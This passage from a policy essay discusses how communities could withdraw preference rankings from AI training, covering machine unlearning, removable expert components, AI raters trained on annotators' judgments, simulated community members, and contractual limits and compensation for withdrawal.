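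Liu and colleagues then used the revised reward model to train the language model further. They worked with models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, a version of Anthropic's early public dataset, and a set of summaries. GPT-4 preferred the smallest model's answers to those from before reinforcement learning 78.5% of the time, up from 68.0%.

However, they were trying to improve the model's answers, and that aim conflicts with withdrawal. They changed the model's behaviour on prompts it had answered badly and kept its behaviour on other prompts close to the original, since the same comparisons might be useful there. A community that withdraws its rankings wants their influence removed on every prompt. *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* (2025) also used preference datasets to improve a model's behaviour, and found that unlearning bad examples sometimes made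 the behaviour worse. Neither experiment shows that a community's judgments can be removed on request.

Researchers usually test unlearning by looking for traces of the withdrawn data, because a developer that had a model retrained without the data for comparison could simply use that model. Xu and colleagues describe attempts to guess whether a record was in the training data, to extract it with prompts designed to reveal it, or to recover it by rounding the model's numbers, which developers often do to save memory. *LACUNA* (2026) describes a test in which researchers made models unlearn 100 people's profiles, trained them on new personal data, and then prompted them 200 times to see which profiles resurfaced. Some profiles appeared hard to unlearn whatever the method.

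These tests suit text better than rankings. Xu and colleagues compare 15 benchmarks on subjects such as invented authors, news articles and hazardous knowledge, but none covers preference data. Extracting a ranking proves little, because a guess between A and B is right half the time. A better check might use influence functions, which *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) applies to reward models to estimate how individual judgments affect them. The estimate depends on a small set of validation examples, and the council could supply its 600 test rankings as those examples.

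Unlearning can also reveal the data it is meant to remove. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that this can happen when someone compares the versions of a model from before and after unlearning. If the withdrawn rankings concern a restricted ceremony, the developer shouldn't let outsiders have both versions.

### Components that can be switched off

Some researchers have designed models so that data is easy to remove later. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model trained on public text. Each data owner freezes a copy and uses its own machines to train an extra component, called an expert, so the data never leaves those machines. The finished model combines the experts, and a router selects which of them process each piece of text. Removing an owner's expert removes the influence of that owner's data, because no other expert was trained on it.

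The researchers tested this with seven collections standing in for private data, including news, code and Reddit posts. When they removed the news expert, the model wrote worse news articles but did about as well on unrelated tasks. In a smaller version with four collections, FlexOlmo's average score was 47.8. A model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much, so keeping the data separate reduced performance fairly modestly.

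An expert can still reveal the data it was trained on. Given the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents, the model reproduced 0.7% of them nearly word for word, compared with 0.1% for a model not trained on the collection. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model can reveal about any one record. A developer that keeps a copy of the expert can also start using it again.

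FlexOlmo learned from text, and its method may not transfer to human feedback. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to later training, with experts for mathematics, code, software tools and safety. The resulting model scored 49.1 overall, compared with 50.5 for full retraining. But freezing the shared parts no longer worked. The expert for software tools scored 20.3 on tool use with those parts frozen and 46.4 when some of them could change.

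Morrison and colleagues therefore let the experts alter the shared parts and averaged the results. Removing an expert afterwards would probably leave some of its influence in that average, though they didn't test this. They used example answers and tasks that a program can check, but no preference data. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) lets experts specialise without assigning them subjects in advance. This makes it convenient to run part of a model, but no expert belongs to a particular data owner.

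*GRIP* (2026) found that in mixture-of-experts models, existing unlearning methods can train the router to avoid an expert without removing the knowledge stored in it. The model then seems to have lost the knowledge, but someone with full access can force the expert into use and recover the knowledge.

There may be a simpler way to switch off the influence of rankings. The chatbot could write several answers to each question, and the community's reward model could choose among them before the user sees one. If the developer never trained the chatbot on the reward model's scores, disconnecting the reward model would end its influence at once. The drawbacks are that the chatbot has to write several answers every time and that all of them may fail to follow the community's rule.

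### AI raters trained on human judgments

A developer can delete all the rankings and still benefit from them. Suppose that before deleting them, it trains an AI rater on the 6,000 rankings and the annotators' reasons, and uses the rater to judge 600,000 new pairs. The new dataset contains no rows from the community, but its judgments depend on what the rater learned from members. The developer also has less reason to return to the community or pay it again.

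Using annotators' rankings to train an AI rater is secondary use, even if the annotators agreed to "model training", because they probably did not understand that they were training an AI to replace them. An agreement should require separate permission for this use and treat both the rater and its judgments as derived from the community's data. The developer would need to record which rater made each judgment. A reward model that the developer keeps after deleting the rankings is also an AI rater, so the same rule should apply to it.

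A general chatbot that checks answers against a published rule doesn't raise this problem, because it uses none of the community's rankings. But it may judge poorly, as happened in the Samiksha project. Training an AI rater on local people's ratings would probably improve it, so developers have a reason to want those ratings and communities have a reason to set terms for their use.

### Simulated community members

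A developer without a community's permission can still ask a chatbot to answer as a member would. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) tested this substitution by comparing four language models with human participants, using 16 demographic identities and studies with 3,200 people in total. The models' answers tended to be closer to what outsiders think of a group than to what its members say about themselves. They also varied less than real members' answers did.

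Both problems have plausible causes in training. Online text seldom states who wrote it, so a phrase such as "a blind person" appears more often in other people's descriptions than beside blind people's own words. Training also rewards probable answers, which makes unusual opinions rarer. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that different prompting techniques reduced these problems but did not remove them. The problems would probably be worse for a community with 2,000 speakers and little published writing than for the large groups they studied.

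Some researchers still proposed simulation in 2026, as in *Demographic Pluralism*, and it has some reasonable uses. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson accept that it may be justified when taking part could harm people, or as a supplement to human answers. For example, a team designing questions about domestic violence might test the questions on a chatbot before asking any woman to relive her experience.

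More accurate simulation wouldn't solve the problem, because if the families refuse to explain who may recite the chant, a chatbot that imitates them convincingly comes closer to revealing what they withheld. Cunningham and colleagues point out that communities may prefer that a system not recognise some speech, for reasons of protocol, privacy or resistance to surveillance.

A community that has refused usually has no contract to enforce, so any limits on the developer have to come from its own policy or from law. At a minimum, the developer shouldn't use simulated community members to answer questions the community declined, or present the simulated answers as the community's view. The chatbot could still answer users from public sources and cite them.

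### Limits on withdrawal

Developers have a good argument against an unlimited right to withdraw. Suppose a company has agreements with 100 communities, and each has a 5% chance of withdrawing in a given year. The company should expect five withdrawals a year. If each required four weeks of retraining and testing, the company would spend 20 weeks of the year on removals. Its customers would have to adapt to each new version. A council could also threaten to withdraw just before a launch to get better terms.

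The law doesn't clearly require this much. Article 17 of the GDPR gives individuals a right to have personal data erased, and researchers often take this right to cover trained models. Bogen and colleagues say this is still disputed, and that deleting a whole model because of one person's request would be an extreme reading. They mention that requests could be collected and the model retrained periodically. If the company retrained on two fixed dates a year, its five expected withdrawals would require at most two rounds of retraining.

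A cut-off date would give both sides more certainty. The developer would give a month's notice before finalizing the training set and say which models would use it, and annotators and the council could withdraw data freely until the set was final. If they withdrew rankings later, the developer could keep the current model in service for a limited period, perhaps a year, but couldn't use those rankings in future versions.

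To keep withdrawn rankings out of future versions, the agreement should require the next version to start from a model that never learned from those rankings. Developers often build a new model from an old one or train it on the old one's answers, and either would carry the rankings' influence forward. This requirement is the most expensive part of the compromise, and a developer that hasn't kept such a model can't honestly offer it.

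Compensation is useful when removing data from a trained model would be expensive and achieve little. One annotator's 100 rankings are 0.05% of the pool, and retraining a chatbot to remove them would change almost nothing. She could reasonably accept deletion from the files, exclusion from the next version and a payment. But if the payment costs less than retraining, the developer can pay it and ignore the withdrawal. Annotators who withdraw should therefore have a right to payment in addition to the bar on using their data in future versions.

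Money is a poor remedy if the chant is disclosed. For restricted knowledge, the agreement could require the developer to block the words immediately and retrain without waiting for the next fixed date, with funds set aside for one such removal. The cut-off shouldn't protect a developer that broke the agreement, for example by training on rankings it was allowed to use only for testing. Otherwise a developer could gain a right to keep using the data by training on it quickly.
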